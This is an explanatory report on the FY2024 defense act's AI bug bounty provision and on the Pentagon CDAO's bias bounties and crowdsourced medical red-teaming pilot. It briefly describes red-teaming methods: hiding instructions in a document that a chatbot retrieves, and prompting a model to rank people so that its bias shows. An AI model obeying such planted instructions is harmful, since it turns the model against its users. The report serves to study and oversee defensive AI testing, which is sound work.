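# The FY2024 defense act and the Pentagon's AI bug and bias bounties

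## Where did the idea of a Pentagon AI bug bounty come from, and who sponsored it?

In December 2023 the United States Congress directed the Department of Defense (DoD) to develop a bug bounty program for the large AI models it was building into its missions and operations. A bug bounty pays outsiders for finding and reporting flaws in a system. Section 1542 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2024 assigns this task to the head of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central office for data and AI. Four senators, two from each party, had proposed the idea that summer. The CDAO also pursued a related kind of contest, the bias bounty, which pays people for showing that an AI system treats groups unfairly. The law does not mention bias bounties, and the office was looking for a contractor to run one in July 2023, five months before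 Congress passed the law.

### The defense bill as a vehicle for AI policy

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly law in which Congress sets policy and authorizes spending for the DoD and for the nuclear weapons programs of the Department of Energy. LegiList's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* explains that budget authority comes from separate appropriations laws. An NDAA can therefore order a bounty program without providing the money to pay outsiders for their findings.

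Congress also passes the NDAA reliably. Fiscal year 2024 was the 63rd in a row for which it enacted one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2024 NDAA Funding Authorizations and Legislative Activity*. CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls it one of the few annual "must-pass" bills, so members attach proposals to it that would struggle to get floor time on their own. They had particular reason to do this with AI proposals in 2023, because broad AI legislation was still a distant goal. Small items in must-pass bills were the only changes Congress was making to AI policy, according to Axios' *What you need to know about AI in the NDAA* (2023).

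### Bounties at the Pentagon before AI

In a bug bounty, the owner of a system permits outsiders to test it within published limits on targets and methods. Researchers look for flaws and report them. The owner's staff or a contractor reproduces each flaw, discards duplicates and pays the first finder, usually more for a more serious flaw. Engineers then fix the flaws. MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology, describes bounties as a quick and cheap way for the DoD to find unknown vulnerabilities before an adversary does. A vulnerability disclosure program also accepts reports from outsiders but doesn't pay for them.

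The DoD had used bounties since the spring of 2016, when Defense Secretary Ash Carter opened a handful of the department's public websites to vetted hackers under the name Hack the Pentagon. It was the federal government's first bug bounty. More than 1,400 people registered, and they found 138 flaws that qualified for payment. The pilot cost about $150,000, roughly half of which went to the hackers, and Carter said that a conventional outside audit would have cost more than $1 million. The Army and the Air Force soon ran bounties of their own. By 2023, the Pentagon already accepted the practice of paying outsiders to break into its systems, and the senators' proposal extended it from websites to AI models.

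The CDAO was well suited to run the bounty. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced the office in 2021, and in 2022 it absorbed several older units, including the Defense Digital Service, the team behind Hack the Pentagon. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmakers pass AI ‘Group of Four’ amendments package in Senate NDAA*, the CDAO had also led a pilot of a vulnerability disclosure program, though it was not specific to AI.

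### From a floor amendment to Section 1542

The AI bounty surfaced late in the drafting of the defense bill. Both armed services committees had finished their versions in June 2023, and the full House had passed its bill on July 14, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2024 NDAA* (2024). On July 18, Chuck Schumer of New York, the Democratic majority leader, described the proposal on the Senate floor as part of an AI amendment he had worked on with Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana and Democrat Martin Heinrich of New Mexico (Congressional Record, 2023).

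The amendment had just gone into the managers' package, a bundle of changes that the senators steering a bill agree to accept together. This one held 51 amendments: 21 from Republicans, 21 from Democrats and 9 from both. On July 19 Schumer offered a substitute for the whole bill on behalf of Jack Reed, the committee's chair, that combined the committee's text with additional provisions. The bounty was thus added under the majority leader's name after the committee's drafting sessions in June, as the bill headed to the floor.

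Rounds then introduced the idea as a separate bill, S. 2502, the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Bug Bounty Act of 2023* (2023), on July 26. The Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. Its text closely resembles what became law, including the 180-day deadline for developing a program, but it calls the responsible official the Chief "Data" rather than Chief "Digital" and Artificial Intelligence Officer. The bill went no further, and AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Bug Bounty Act of 2023*, an entry in an online archive of AI laws and policies, lists it as defunct. Because Schumer had described the amendment eight days earlier, S. 2502 looks like a companion to the provision in the defense bill rather than its origin. Rounds may have wanted to put his name on the idea or keep it available if negotiators dropped the provision, but his reasons are unclear.

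The Senate passed its defense bill, S. 2226, on July 27 by 86 to 11. The bounty was in section 6097, one of four provisions labeled "AI, Group of Four" after their sponsors. The other three called for a study of vulnerabilities in military AI, a report on data sharing within the DoD, and reports from financial regulators on gaps in their knowledge of AI in the industries they oversee. Right after the vote, the Senate replaced the entire text of the House's bill, H.R. 2670, with that of S. 2226 and passed it, so each chamber had its own version of H.R. 2670.

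The House and Senate did not reconcile their bills until December. They held a formal conference, which they had skipped for the previous two defense bills. According to a booklet from the Office of Rep. Hal Rogers, the House voted 393 to 27 on September 19 to go to conference, the Senate agreed 90 to 8 on November 15, and the negotiators, 71 representatives and 25 senators, met in open session on November 29. On October 17, Rounds introduced the AI Advancement Act of 2023 (S. 3050), with Schumer, Heinrich and Young as cosponsors. Like the July package, it covered the bounty, the vulnerability study, data sharing and the financial regulators. The four senators then had the bounty in three bills before Congress (the defense bill, S. 2502 and S. 3050), of which only the defense bill became law.

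On December 6, the negotiators filed their conference report, the agreed text that both chambers then vote on. The Senate approved it on December 13 by 87 to 13, and the House on December 14 by 310 to 118. The House voted under suspension of the rules, which limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority. President Joe Biden signed the bill on December 22, 2023, as Public Law 118-31. The bounty had moved from section 6097 to section 1542, in a subtitle on artificial intelligence that also included the vulnerability study and a prize competition for detecting and watermarking AI-generated content.

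On the day of the House vote, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, singled out the bounty and the prize competition for praise in *CAIP Applauds Passage of NDAA* (2023). The group's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, said the AI provisions would improve the safety and reliability of military AI.

### What the sponsors wanted

In the July 18 speech, Schumer argued that the amendment would strengthen oversight of AI in national security and that the bounty would "help sniff out vulnerability in AI systems used by the DOD." He also said the defense bill was the Senate's first chance that year "to pass real AI legislation." Schumer was then promising a much broader AI bill after a round of listening sessions in the autumn, and the four sponsors were hosting three AI briefings for senators that summer. In a letter to colleagues, they called the recent advances in AI "astounding" and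 urged the Senate to keep up with the technology's potential and risks. The bounty was small and the Pentagon already knew how to run one, so senators could vote for it without first settling how the government should regulate AI in general.

Rounds presented the proposal more as a way to learn what AI the military had. The day after Schumer's speech, the senator told Fox News that the amendment was meant to establish, "on a department-by-department basis", where the government used AI, what its plans were and how it would defend against others' AI. Rounds also wanted the DoD to explain how it would coordinate its AI systems and bring in people who understood them. Rounds called the provisions a "very simple first step" and said they were not "all-inclusive".

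Rounds described the bounty less precisely than the amendment did. He spoke of a system "where we find bugs that use AI" and of having other ways to protect against them, which sounds like a defense against AI-driven attacks. The amendment covered flaws in the models that the DoD itself was adopting. Rounds may have been speaking loosely, or he may have had a wider program in mind than the one in the draft. Neither Rounds in that interview nor Schumer on the floor mentioned bias. Both used computer security terms, with Schumer speaking of vulnerabilities and Rounds of bugs and protection.

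Fox News reported that Rounds had worked on the idea for more than a year, which would date it to mid-2022 at the latest, some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If so, the emphasis on generative models in the 2023 text probably came later, when those models had become the obvious concern.

Rounds also told Fox News that the amendment's proposals drew on recommendations in an AI commission's report "from last year", in the outlet's paraphrase. The article does not name the commission. Judging by subject, the most likely candidate is the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 to advise on AI and defense. But it published its final report in March 2021 and closed later that year, while a report from "last year" would date from 2022. Either Rounds or the reporter had the year wrong, or Rounds meant another document.

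### Did the House propose a bounty too?

Accounts differ on whether the House had its own version. CSET compared the two chambers' bills before the conference and found the bounty only in the Senate's. DefenseScoop likewise called it a "Senate-proposed program". But *Lawmakers Advance Artificial Intelligence Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bill* (2023), written by the law firm Akin Gump the day after negotiators filed the final text, describes Section 1542 as a provision "included in both the House and Senate bills."

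CSET's comparison, which places the bounty only in the Senate bill, is better supported than Akin Gump's summary, which attributes it to both bills. CSET gives section numbers for the provisions in each chamber's bill, and for the bounty it lists section 6097 in the Senate bill and nothing in the House bill. It lists some other provisions under both chambers, such as a ban on funds for the Wuhan Institute of Virology, so the blank doesn't come from how CSET built the table. Akin Gump gives no House section number for the bounty. Its summary also attributes six other provisions to both bills, including the council that oversees the CDAO's work and a chief AI officer for the State Department. CSET found all six only in the Senate bill, which suggests that Akin Gump's seven errors have a common cause.

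The Senate's substitution of July 27 may be that cause. It put the Senate's own text into H.R. 2670, so anyone searching by bill number would have found the bounty under both S. 2226 and H.R. 2670, and could easily have mistaken the H.R. 2670 version for the House's work. This explanation is imperfect, because the same substitution also put the watermarking competition into H.R. 2670, yet Akin Gump credits that competition to the Senate alone.

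The House had its own proposals on military AI. Its bill would have had the CDAO develop a process for checking whether the DoD's AI systems worked properly and fixing those that did not. Marc Molinaro, a New York Republican, had added a study of weak points in US defenses that an adversary's AI could exploit. Both proposals had a purpose similar to a bounty's, but neither would have paid outsiders to find flaws. The evidence therefore suggests that the bounty began as a Senate provision, which the House accepted in conference. This conclusion is based on CSET's comparison and the order of events, not on the joint explanatory statement in House Report 118-301, in which the negotiators explain how they settled the differences between the bills.

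## What does section 1542 require, and does it cover bias?

Section 1542 requires the officer in charge to design a bounty program and brief Congress, but lets the officer decide whether to run the program. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle E ("Artificial Intelligence")* (2023), subsection (a) covers the program, subsection (b) calls for the briefing, and subsection (c) defines the AI models concerned.

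### What the officer must do and may do

Under the first paragraph, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who heads the CDAO, "shall develop a bug bounty program" for the foundational AI models that the DoD is integrating into its missions and operations. The officer had 180 days from enactment on December 22, 2023, so the deadline was June 19, 2024.

Two paragraphs later, the section says that the officer "may carry out the program". In a statute, "shall" normally imposes a duty and "may" gives permission, so an officer who finished a plan by June 19 but never opened the program to researchers would have obeyed the law. Summaries of the provision tend to miss this. AGORA's summary describes an order to the Secretary of Defense to "implement" a bounty program, which gets both the official and the verb wrong. CSET's *FY2024 NDAA Emerging Technology Provisions Tracker* describes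 an order to the CDAO to "develop and implement" one. CSET was summarizing the Senate's version, but that version very probably made implementation optional too, because the sponsors' separate bills of July and October both did.

The act does not define what it means to develop a program without running it. Judging by how bounties work, a finished plan would list the models open to testing and the permitted methods, define a valid report, and set the payments. Section 1542 leaves all of this to the officer. It also doesn't require the DoD to fix or publish the flaws that researchers find. The officer "may collaborate" with the heads of other federal departments and agencies that have expertise in cybersecurity and AI.

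The contracts clause requires the Secretary of Defense, rather than the officer, to ensure, "as may be appropriate", that any contract the Secretary enters into "allows for participation in the bug bounty program". This permission matters when a private company owns the model, because the company's license may forbid outsiders to probe it, and a researcher who ignored the license would risk a lawsuit. Congress evidently expected the DoD to use commercial models, because section 1544 of the same act requires a plan for identifying relevant large language models on the market and making them available, where appropriate, on classified networks.

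The clause doesn't specify who is to participate. It could mean that the vendor submits its model for testing, or that the vendor's staff may join as testers. The first reading makes more sense, since a bounty needs access to the model more than it needs the vendor's employees. The clause also refers to contracts that the Secretary "enters into", so it does not clearly cover agreements already in force.

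Under a rule of construction, nothing in subsection (a) requires the DoD to use any foundational model, or to run the bounty program for the purpose of integrating one. A model therefore does not have to go through the bounty program before the military adopts it. Section 1542 would not prevent a command from putting a new chatbot into service without testing by outside researchers, although other testing rules might.

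The officer's second firm duty was to brief the congressional defense committees (the armed services committees and the defense appropriators of both chambers) within a year of enactment, by December 22, 2024. The briefing had to cover the development and implementation of the bug bounty programs that the officer "considers relevant" to the section, and the officer's long-term plans for them. This provision uses the plural "programs" and lets the officer choose which ones to cover, so the officer could have included bounties quite different from the one in subsection (a).

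Section 1542 requires only one briefing, with no yearly updates. It does not require a written report or public disclosure, so the officer could satisfy it with a closed meeting and slides. The briefing was due six months after the program, so Congress had no formal way under the section to learn in June 2024 whether the officer had met the program deadline. The section sets no penalty for missing either deadline.

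### How the text changed in 2023

Mike Rounds's stand-alone bill of July 26, S. 2502, was blunter than section 1542, the text that became law. The table compares both with S. 3050, the four sponsors' October bill.

| | S. 2502 (July 26, 2023) | S. 3050 (October 17, 2023) | Section 1542 (December 22, 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to develop a program | Within 180 days | Within 180 days, subject to appropriations | Within 180 days, subject to appropriations |
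| Running the program | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| What researchers test | "Products" the DoD is incorporating | "Models" the DoD is integrating into missions and operations | Same as S. 3050 |
| Contracts that must allow participation | Any contract | Any contract, "as may be appropriate" | Any contract, "as may be appropriate" |
| Definition of a foundational model | None | Yes | Yes, almost word for word |
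| Briefing to Congress | One, within a year | One, within a year | One, within a year |
| Official responsible | Chief Data and AI Officer | Chief Data and AI Officer | Chief Digital and AI Officer |

The new wording is older than S. 3050. DefenseScoop quoted the amendment that the Senate passed on July 27, which already had the definition, the word "models" and the phrase "as may be appropriate". Rounds had introduced S. 2502 only the day before, so he seems to have filed an earlier draft of the text. DefenseScoop did not quote the condition about appropriations, but it appears in S. 3050, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act of 2023* (2023), so the sponsors had added it by October 17 at the latest.

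The duty to develop a program is "subject to the availability of appropriations", and that money had to come from a separate law. S. 2502 would have required the officer to develop a program within 180 days even without funds. Under the final text, the officer could cite a lack of funds as a reason for not developing one. That excuse is limited because writing a plan takes some staff time, while the large costs of a bounty (the payments to researchers and the contractor that handles their reports) arise only if the officer chooses to run it. The condition also appears only in the paragraph on developing the program, so an officer with no program and no money still had to brief Congress.

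The added phrase "as may be appropriate" lets the Secretary leave the bounty language out of contracts where it has no use. S. 2502 lacked the phrase and, read literally, would have required every DoD contract to allow for participation in an AI bounty, including contracts for fuel and boots. But the act gives no test for what is appropriate, so the Secretary could also leave the language out of a contract for an AI model if, say, the vendor objected or the work was classified. An outsider would find it hard to show that this broke the requirement. The sponsors could have limited the clause to contracts for foundational models, which would have excluded irrelevant contracts and kept the requirement firm.

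The change from "products" to "models" is easier to miss. A chatbot as a product includes a login page, stored documents and filters on what users may type, as well as the model that writes the answers. A program for products would cover flaws in all of these, whereas a program for models might cover only the model itself. Many attacks exploit the connection between the model and the rest of the product, for instance by hiding instructions in a document that the chatbot retrieves. The officer had good reason to include such attacks. The heading of subsection (a) still uses the word "Products", apparently left over from the earlier draft, but the operative sentence uses "models".

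### Which models count?

The long title of S. 2502 mentioned "dual-use foundational" models, meaning models with both civilian and military uses, but the bill defined no terms. The enacted text defines a foundational AI model as an "adaptive generative model" that developers have trained on "a broad set of unlabeled data sets" and that "may be used for different tasks with minimal fine-tuning." Data are unlabeled when nobody has marked each item with the right answer. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples to fit a general model to a particular job.

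The act does not define "adaptive". The word probably means that developers can adapt the model to new uses, as the rest of the definition describes. If it meant that the model keeps learning after release, the definition would exclude most language models, because developers normally fix a model's parameters before releasing it. Congress is very unlikely to have intended that in a provision about models the Pentagon was then adopting.

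A general-purpose chatbot fits the definition most clearly. The language model behind it generates text, and its developers trained it first on a large amount of ordinary writing. Microsoft's *A deep generative model trifecta* describes an early version of this approach, in which OpenAI trained its first GPT model in 2018 on diverse unlabeled text and then fine-tuned it separately for each language task. Chatbot developers usually later train the model on answers that people have written or rated, which are a kind of labeled data. This shouldn't take the model outside the definition, which requires broad training on unlabeled data but doesn't rule out other training.

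A medical summarizer is harder to classify. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a general language model on clinical notes to summarize patients' records. The general model plainly meets the definition, and summarizing records is one of the "different tasks" to which a developer can adapt it. Whether the tuned version still meets the definition depends on how one reads "may be used". On a narrow reading, it doesn't, because it now has a single job. On a broader reading, it does, because it keeps most of what it learned from the general text and a developer could tune it again, perhaps to draft referral letters. The broader reading is better, because a military hospital that adopts the summarizer also adopts the general model inside it, and the narrow reading would exempt models just when the DoD starts using them. A summarizer trained from scratch on records paired with doctors' summaries would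 not meet the definition, because it would lack the broad unlabeled training.

Section 1542's bounty requirement does not cover an image classifier trained on labeled pictures. An example is a model that sorts aerial photographs into those with tanks and those without, after training on thousands of pictures that analysts had labeled. It does not meet the requirement of unlabeled data, and it is not generative either. Microsoft explains that a generative model captures how the data themselves are distributed, while a discriminative model draws boundaries between classes, which is all this classifier does. Mistaking a bus for a tank could matter far more than a chatbot's bad answer, but section 1542 does not require a bounty to look for such mistakes. The section does not forbid the officer to run one, and the officer could have described it in the briefing as a relevant program.

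### Can a "bug" be a bias?

Section 1542 never mentions bias, fairness or discrimination, and it does not define "bug" or "bug bounty program". Any claim that it covers bias must depend on the ordinary meaning of those terms and on the surrounding provisions.

One of those provisions, section 1544(a)(2)(C), does name bias. It requires the Secretary of Defense to issue department-wide guidance that defines the outcomes of strategies and plans for "the identification and mitigation of bias in artificial intelligence algorithms". The guidance was due on April 20, 2024, 120 days after enactment and two months before the bounty program, and the Secretary had to brief the defense committees on section 1544 by May 20. Because the provision covers AI algorithms in general, it includes the image classifier that section 1542 leaves out. But it requires only guidance and doesn't mention inviting outsiders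 to look for bias or paying them for finding it. It also doesn't define bias, so the word could mean unfair treatment of groups of people or, more technically, any systematic error.

The best case for reading "bug" to include bias starts with how AI models fail. A bug in ordinary software is usually a coding mistake that makes the program do something its designers did not intend, but a language model can go wrong without any coding mistake because its behavior comes from training. If the medical summarizer omitted chest pain more often from women's records than from men's, a doctor would call that a defect, and the hospital would want to know about it as urgently as it would a data leak. Axios also described the bounty broadly, as a program for "detecting flaws" in foundational models. Congress defined the models but not "bug," which suggests that it trusted the officer to set the scope.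 In section 1544, the same Congress treated bias in military AI as something to find and reduce, and a bounty is one way to find it.

The usual meaning of "bug bounty" weighs against this reading. The Pentagon's bug bounties since Hack the Pentagon had paid for security vulnerabilities, and when Congress uses an established term without defining it, readers normally assume that it has its established meaning. Evidence from 2023 also supports the security reading. In his July 18 speech, printed in full in the Congressional Record (2023), Schumer said the bounties would find "vulnerability", and in the same sentence assigned "explainability and similar issues" to separate risk studies. (Explainability is how well people can tell why a system gave the answer it did.) CSET understood the provision as a search for "security vulnerabilities". Under the section, the officer may consult agencies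 with expertise in cybersecurity and AI, but the consultation provision doesn't mention civil rights or equal treatment.

Section 1544 is also evidence against reading section 1542 to cover bias, since it shows that Congress could write "bias" when it meant bias. This argument would be stronger if the same drafters had written both provisions. According to CSET, the Senate's guidance on AI strategy was in section 222 of its bill, far from the bounty in section 6097, and the two ended up side by side only in the final act. The senators who drafted the bounty may never have compared its wording with the other provision's. If so, the omission of bias is little evidence of whether they would have objected to including it, though it is still no evidence that they required it.

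The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333*, which Representative Ross of North Carolina offered in June 2026, uses broader wording. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology support voluntary reporting of "artificial intelligence flaws", a term that covers bias much more naturally than "bug" does. A 2026 proposal can't settle what Congress meant in 2023, but it shows that drafters have a simple word available when they want to cover more than computer security terms do.

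The stronger argument is that section 1542 does not require the program to cover bias. A program that paid only for security flaws would have satisfied the law, while one that paid only for bias would have been hard to justify as the required program, because it would have missed the vulnerabilities that Schumer described to the Senate. The officer was still free to add bias to the program, or to count a separate bias bounty among the "relevant" programs in the briefing. The CDAO began searching for a bias bounty contractor before the law existed, so it cannot have started the search in order to comply.

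## How did the Pentagon's AI office carry out the mandate?

The CDAO posted its call for a bias bounty contractor on July 12, 2023, six days before Schumer described the AI amendment on the Senate floor. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon looking for contractors to set up AI ‘bias bounty’ programs* (2023) quotes the notice. The office wanted a vendor to set up and run a first contest on a large language model or another generative system. The vendor would recruit and vet researchers, judge their submissions, and suggest ways to reduce the biases they found. By the end of the contract, the DoD expected to have the tools to run its own bias bounties.

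Edwards reported for the news site ExecutiveGov that bidders had until July 21 to submit a two-page paper (*CDAO Issues Industry Call for AI Bias Bounty Program*, 2023). Those who advanced would pitch to contracting officers and answer questions about their experience with bounties, defense work and tools for finding algorithmic bias.

While that project was under way, the CDAO started a separate bounty unrelated to AI models. It announced this bounty on December 14, 2023, the day the House approved the final defense bill. Earlier Pentagon bounties had run for short, fixed periods. According to the CDAO's *Continuous Bounty* (2023), this one would last a year, with an option to extend, and would start with the public websites of the Defense Digital Service. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounties for clients, brought in researchers by invitation. It could also have them looking within 72 hours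 for a newly discovered critical flaw anywhere in the DoD's public-facing systems.

The bounty covered ordinary cybersecurity. The office planned to extend it to "CDAO assets and beyond", which could have included AI models, but the announcement did not mention any plan to include them. The public record does not show whether the CDAO renewed the bounty after the first year.

### The first AI bias bounty

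The CDAO opened its first bias bounty to the public on January 29, 2024, 38 days after Biden signed the defense act. Its Responsible AI Division led the project with advice from the Defense Digital Service. Bugcrowd ran the contest with ConductorAI, a software firm. Entrants did not need to know how to code, according to the launch announcement carried by HSToday (2024). The announcement listed February 27 as the closing date, but the event's website listed March 11 (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon kicks off public bounty for biased chatbots*).

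The contest defined bias more narrowly than the July notice, which had counted any consistent error caused by a mistaken assumption. The contest's rules, quoted in Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems*, adopted "the legal notion of bias", meaning a disproportionate impact on a class of people whom federal law protects. A model that always underestimated how much fuel a convoy needs would be biased under the notice's definition, but finding that error would have earned nothing in the contest.

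The most detailed public account of the contest is securingdev's *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*, written by the winner, a security researcher who worked at GitHub at the time. Entrants typed invented but plausible military tasks into a chat window connected to an open-source language model. When an answer favored or disadvantaged a protected group, they reported it with a button in the same window. Bugcrowd's reviewers checked the reports, and ConductorAI scored them against a rubric. The first 35 researchers to produce five valid findings advanced to a second round, where they competed for prize money.

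The prizes totaled $24,000, about a third of what the first Hack the Pentagon had paid its hackers, and most of the money went to the top three finishers. Unlike in an ordinary bug bounty, the payment for a finding also depended on how everyone else scored, so someone who found one serious bias and stopped would probably have earned little or nothing.

The winner found bias most easily by asking the model to choose between people. The model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men. It steered women toward human resources work and men toward software development. When choosing which companies' proposals should advance, it regularly chose those led by men with traditionally English names. In a fictional medical research project, it favored healthy young men even though the instructions called for a diverse group. The winner also reported biased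 choices about who should attend officer training and whose whistleblower complaint should get priority.

The winner reported that the model had picked the same three people out of five ten times in a row, and put the probability of this happening by chance at less than 0.06%. The actual probability is much lower, about one in a billion if the model had picked each trio at random. But the repetition shows only that the choice was not random. The model might have been responding to the candidates' qualifications or to the order of their names on the list. A better test changes one trait, such as a candidate's sex, and keeps everything else the same. The winner moved toward this method as the second round began.

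Entrants and reviewers often disagreed about which findings were valid. Reviewers rejected several early findings because the model's output qualified a stereotype with a word such as "might" or "likely", as when it described women as likely to be caretakers at home. They reproduced other findings but still rejected them, explaining only that the client saw no bias. About a dozen more lost their valid status when the winner asked Bugcrowd to correct their priority rating.

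The rules may have caused part of this trouble. They described bias both as disproportionate impact and as "prejudice or unfair inaccuracies". A model that keeps choosing men for officer training clearly has a disproportionate impact, but a remark that women are likely to be caretakers fits only the second description because it isn't a decision about anyone. A reviewer can check an ordinary security flaw by repeating the attack and seeing whether it opens the system. The bias reviewers had no comparable check and, according to the winner, no established way to classify findings.

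The narrow scope also excluded some malfunctions. In one case, the model began to refuse a question about the effects of a change in abortion law on defense policy, then got stuck repeating a single word. Reviewers marked the report "Not Applicable" because it did not show bias. They could have recorded it under a bounty for faults in general.

The CDAO's chief, Craig Martell, said at the launch that the results could "powerfully impact" the DoD's AI policies. The public record does not show how many people entered, how many findings the reviewers accepted, or whether any policy changed as a result. The winner alone submitted 150 findings, not all of which were necessarily confirmed as biases. Bugcrowd later cited its work for the CDAO when marketing its AI services to other customers.

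The open-source chatbot tested in the contest fits section 1542's definition of a foundation model. But none of these accounts names the model or indicates that the DoD was using it, and the launch announcement does not mention section 1542.

### The second exercise and the medical pilot

The same announcement said a second bias bounty would "soon follow" and named BiasBounty.AI as a partner alongside the team running the first. No public record shows that a second bounty took place under that name, but the CDAO may have turned it into something else. The announcement called the first exercise the "public" one, which suggests that the second would be restricted, and the office's next known exercise was open only to military health staff. No official document connects that exercise, whose contractor was the technology nonprofit Humane Intelligence, to the promised bounty.

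That exercise was part of the Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming (CAIRT) Assurance Program, which the CDAO used to gather test data from large groups of people. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. The DoD announced the results on January 2, 2025, in a release that OrangeSlices AI reposted as *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. The release also mentions an earlier CAIRT exercise "utilizing a financial bounty" in the spring of 2024. This was probably the first bias bounty, and the release dates it only approximately, but it could have been the missing second one.

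More than 200 clinicians and health analysts from the Defense Health Agency, the military's medical university and the armed services took part in the medical pilot. They compared how well three popular language models summarized clinical notes and gave medical advice as a chatbot. The pilot took place in the fall of 2024, according to the Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025). A DoD spokesperson said in DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’* (2025) that the participants were volunteers and used fictional cases instead of real patients' data.

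Clinicians had an advantage over the public entrants in the first bounty because they could recognize a summary that read well but left out something medically important. But they worked for the organizations that might adopt the models, so they were less independent than the outsiders a bug bounty normally relies on.

The exercise produced more than 800 "findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases", or about four per participant. The DoD did not define a finding, which could have been a single bad answer that one participant flagged or a flaw that reviewers had reproduced and checked against other reports. The word "potential" suggests the first. The DoD also did not publish the number of conversations, how serious the findings were, or how many were vulnerabilities rather than biases, so readers cannot tell from the total how often the models failed. The spokesperson told DefenseScoop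 that some biases concerned demographics and would not share much more.

The DoD also withheld the names of the models. The spokesperson said the organizers had masked them "to prevent bias and ensure data anonymity during the evaluation". That is a good reason to hide the names from participants, who might trust a familiar brand, but it does not explain why they stayed secret after the testing ended. The secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the military later adopted one of the three models.

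All three models very probably met the statute's definition. The DoD called both jobs "prospective" uses, so it was testing tools it might adopt rather than ones its doctors relied on. None of the official accounts mentions paying participants, and the release refers to the earlier exercise as the one with a financial bounty, which suggests that this one had none.

The CDAO planned to turn the results into benchmark datasets, fixed sets of test cases for evaluating future vendors. It was also writing a playbook so that other parts of the DoD could run similar exercises, much as the July 2023 notice had described. In August 2025 Jesus Caban, the Defense Health Agency's chief data and analytics officer, gave a talk on red teaming generative AI for military medicine, according to DVIDS's *MHSRS 2025* (2025), a caption from the military's media service.

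### Did the CDAO meet its deadlines?

The public record does not show whether the CDAO developed the program that section 1542 required by June 19, 2024, or briefed the defense committees by the December 22 deadline. Radha Plumb took over the office in April 2024, after Martell resigned, and led it at both deadlines. The first came about ten weeks after Plumb started.

The known programs compare with the statute as follows.

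| Program | Foundation model tested | Model in DoD use | Payment | Known official link to section 1542 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous bounty, December 2023 | None; it covered public websites | Does not apply | Yes | None |
| First bias bounty, early 2024 | One open-source language model | No evidence of it | Yes, $24,000 in total | None |
| Promised second bias bounty | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None |
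| CAIRT medical pilot, fall 2024 | Three unnamed language models | Uses were "prospective" | No evidence of it | None |

The most natural reading of the mandate is that Congress wanted the DoD to pay outsiders to find security flaws in foundation models it was adopting. None of these programs is known to have done that. The continuous bounty paid for security flaws in websites, and the bias bounty paid people to test a language model only for bias. The medical pilot came closest in subject because it looked for both vulnerabilities and biases in models the military might adopt, but it apparently offered no bounty.

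The CDAO may still have complied, since an unpublished plan and a closed briefing would have met the requirement. By December 2024 the office had at least the continuous bounty and the first bias bounty to report, and it had finished testing for the medical pilot. The press releases do not mention section 1542, but this is weak evidence against compliance because agencies often announce programs without citing the laws behind them.

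The evidence that the law caused the programs is weaker. The search for a bias bounty contractor began before the act, and the contest opened less than six weeks after Biden signed it, so much of the preparation probably came before the signing. The law is more likely to have influenced the medical pilot, which came later and covered vulnerabilities as well as bias. But the office was already interested in crowdsourced testing, which is enough to explain CAIRT without the law.

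### What happened to the programs and their staff?

The CDAO was already shifting its priorities toward faster adoption when it announced the medical results. In December 2024 it closed Task Force Lima, which had studied possible uses of generative AI, and created the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell to put such tools into service, as Nextgov's *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities* (2025) reported. The DoD presented CAIRT as support for that effort and said continued testing would be "critical" to the new cell.

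Many of the people with bounty experience left within months. The Defense Digital Service was the team behind Hack the Pentagon and the continuous bounty, and had advised on the bias bounties. TechRadar's *The entire Pentagon defense technology team is resigning* reported that 11 of its 14 employees planned to accept the Trump administration's deferred resignation offer by the end of April 2025. The team's director, Jennifer Hay, was to leave by May 1. Bonnie Evangelista, the CDAO's former acting deputy for acquisitions and assurance, had also left, according to DefenseScoop's *CDAO’s future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart*. One official told DefenseScoop that the CDAO was "clearly in crisis", while another defended the personnel changes as part of the DoD's search for efficiencies.

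The CDAO also eliminated its chief technology officer's directorate, according to fiscal year 2026 budget papers cited in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of ‘efficiencies’*. On August 14, 2025, the deputy secretary of defense had the office report to the under secretary for research and engineering, according to the CDAO (2025). It had reported directly to the deputy secretary. Some analysts warned that the move could sideline the office's work. But Andrew Mapes, the office's second-ranking official, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change had let it "move much more quickly".

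The Responsible AI Division, which had led the bias bounties and the medical pilot, lasted longer than the bounty team. An organization chart from the CDAO (2025) still included it in February 2025. *Operationalizing AI Assurance* (Johnson, 2025), a slide deck posted that September, identifies Johnson as the DoD's chief of Responsible AI and lists crowdsourcing first among three approaches to testing AI. It also lists red teaming of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, as part of the division's work. Budget papers summarized by HigherGov, a company that compiles government contracting data, describe a Frontier AI Red Teaming Program for testing and benchmarking advanced systems. This program could be CAIRT's closest successor, but neither the slides nor the summary indicates that it invites outsiders or pays them.

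Evidence from 2026 is sparse. The CDAO's *Leadership* page listed no chief of Responsible AI in September, but it covers only the top posts, so the division may still exist. The CDAO's *Hack the Pentagon* page was still online in August and described the Defense Digital Service as running bounties. Given the resignations, that page is more likely to be out of date than to show that the old team survived.

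### Commercial models on GenAI.mil

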